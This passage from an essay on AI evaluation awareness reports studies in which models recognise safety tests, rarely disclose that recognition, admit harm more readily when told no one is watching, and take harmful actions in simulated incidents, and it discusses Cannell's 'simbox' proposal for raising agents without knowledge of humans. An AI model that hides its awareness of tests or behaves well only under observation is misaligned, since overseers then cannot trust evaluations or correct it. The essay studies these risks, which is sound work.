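In 96% of the runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

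Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the suspicion that it is being tested. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that behaves slightly more politely when it suspects a test is a very different problem from one that hides an intention to do harm.

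What a model writes is no longer a good guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%.

A safety test is much less useful if dangerous AIs can usually tell they are being tested. Suppose 10 of every 100 simulated doctors are dangerous. Safe doctors always pass, and the test catches nine out of ten dangerous doctors that don't suspect it. If no dangerous doctor suspects the test, 91 doctors pass and one of them is dangerous, so the test cuts the risk from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that dangerous doctors suspect a test nine times out of ten and behave perfectly whenever they do. On average, 9.1 of the 10 will pass, and the risk among doctors that pass is about 9%, barely lower than before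 the test. Repeating the test won't help much if the doctors recognise it each time.

Apollo Research (2026) describes the second case when it warns that a system capable of deception and aware of evaluations could appear benign in tests and behave differently in use. There is some evidence that what current models disclose depends on who they are told will see their answers. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

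The danger lies in the gap between how often a model suspects a test when it is being tested and how often it does so in real use. If the two rates were equal, and the model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, its suspicion would be a safeguard. The 96% figure covers only a test, so it doesn't measure the gap. Making tests more realistic narrows the gap, but realism was also AISI's reason for connecting models to the internet. The two problems of 2026 are hard to solve together because a well-sealed test is easier to recognise.

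A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its bad behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulations and found that two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 in one exercise. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic was cautious about what the results imply for real-world behaviour.

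Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise testers not to excuse such conduct. In their replications of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. If testers follow this advice, a simulated test remains useful for rejecting an AI. The people watching the town can still learn that a doctor is dangerous by seeing him do something terrible, but they would learn less from years of good behaviour than Chalmers hoped.

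Apollo Research proposes giving outside testers access to a model's internal workings so they can look for awareness the model doesn't put into words. This may help for a while, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

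### Raising minds that have never heard of us

A more radical answer is to go back to training AI without the information about us that language models learn from. In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell proposed raising AI agents in simulated worlds without any knowledge of ours. "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment means roughly how much an agent can affect its own future. Cannell wanted agents that care about helping others get what they value, or at least about leaving them able to pursue it.

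Developers would build brain-inspired agents and let them grow up among other agents in something like a very rich video game. They would measure how capable each design makes its agents and how much those agents give up their own interests to help others. They would discard the worst designs, improve the best and repeat the process. The agents would know nothing of computers or of people outside, so they would have no reason to fake kindness for observers they didn't know existed.

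The simulated town's gatekeeper would release the doctor, whereas Cannell's simbox is chiefly a way to choose a design that developers could then use to train new agents for our world. Developers would not have to release any inhabitant, so none could gain its freedom by appealing to a gatekeeper.

By current standards, very little information about us would leak into the simulation. If developers choose the best of 1,024 designs in each round, each choice reveals 10 bits about their preferences. Twenty rounds reveal 200 bits, which is less than a 55-word message contains. The developers would leak more through the world they design, as Chalmers warned, but still far less than a library contains.

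Developers who kept their agents from information about us would have to give up human writing, their best source of training material so far. The agents would have to learn language and reasoning from a simulated society, which somebody must first create. Training would also be slow. If an agent needs twenty simulated years to mature and the simulation runs a hundred times faster than real life, one generation takes about ten weeks. Developers can raise thousands of agents side by side, but twenty successive generations would still take four years. A company that worked this way would probably fall behind rivals that trained on the internet.

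Gwern's point about constant meddling and Budden's fear of a mind too alien to deal with also apply here. Choosing a design whose agents treat each other kindly only partly answers Budden's fear, because agents that are good neighbours in a simulated village have never met anyone as slow as we might be, or as dependent on them.

The most serious difficulty comes at the end, when an agent's makers must give it everything the simbox kept out, because it cannot cure human diseases or advise a government without learning about humans. The agent will then learn that people test AIs, and its makers will be relying on kindness that they measured in different agents under different conditions. Retraining in stages would let them check for changes after each stage, but each stage would also teach the agent more about what they were checking for.

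Researchers could still use small simboxes for an experiment that is hard to run on language models, which have all been trained on text about tests. They could raise two groups of agents with no knowledge of humans, tell one group that people are watching and will decide its future, and compare how the groups then behave.
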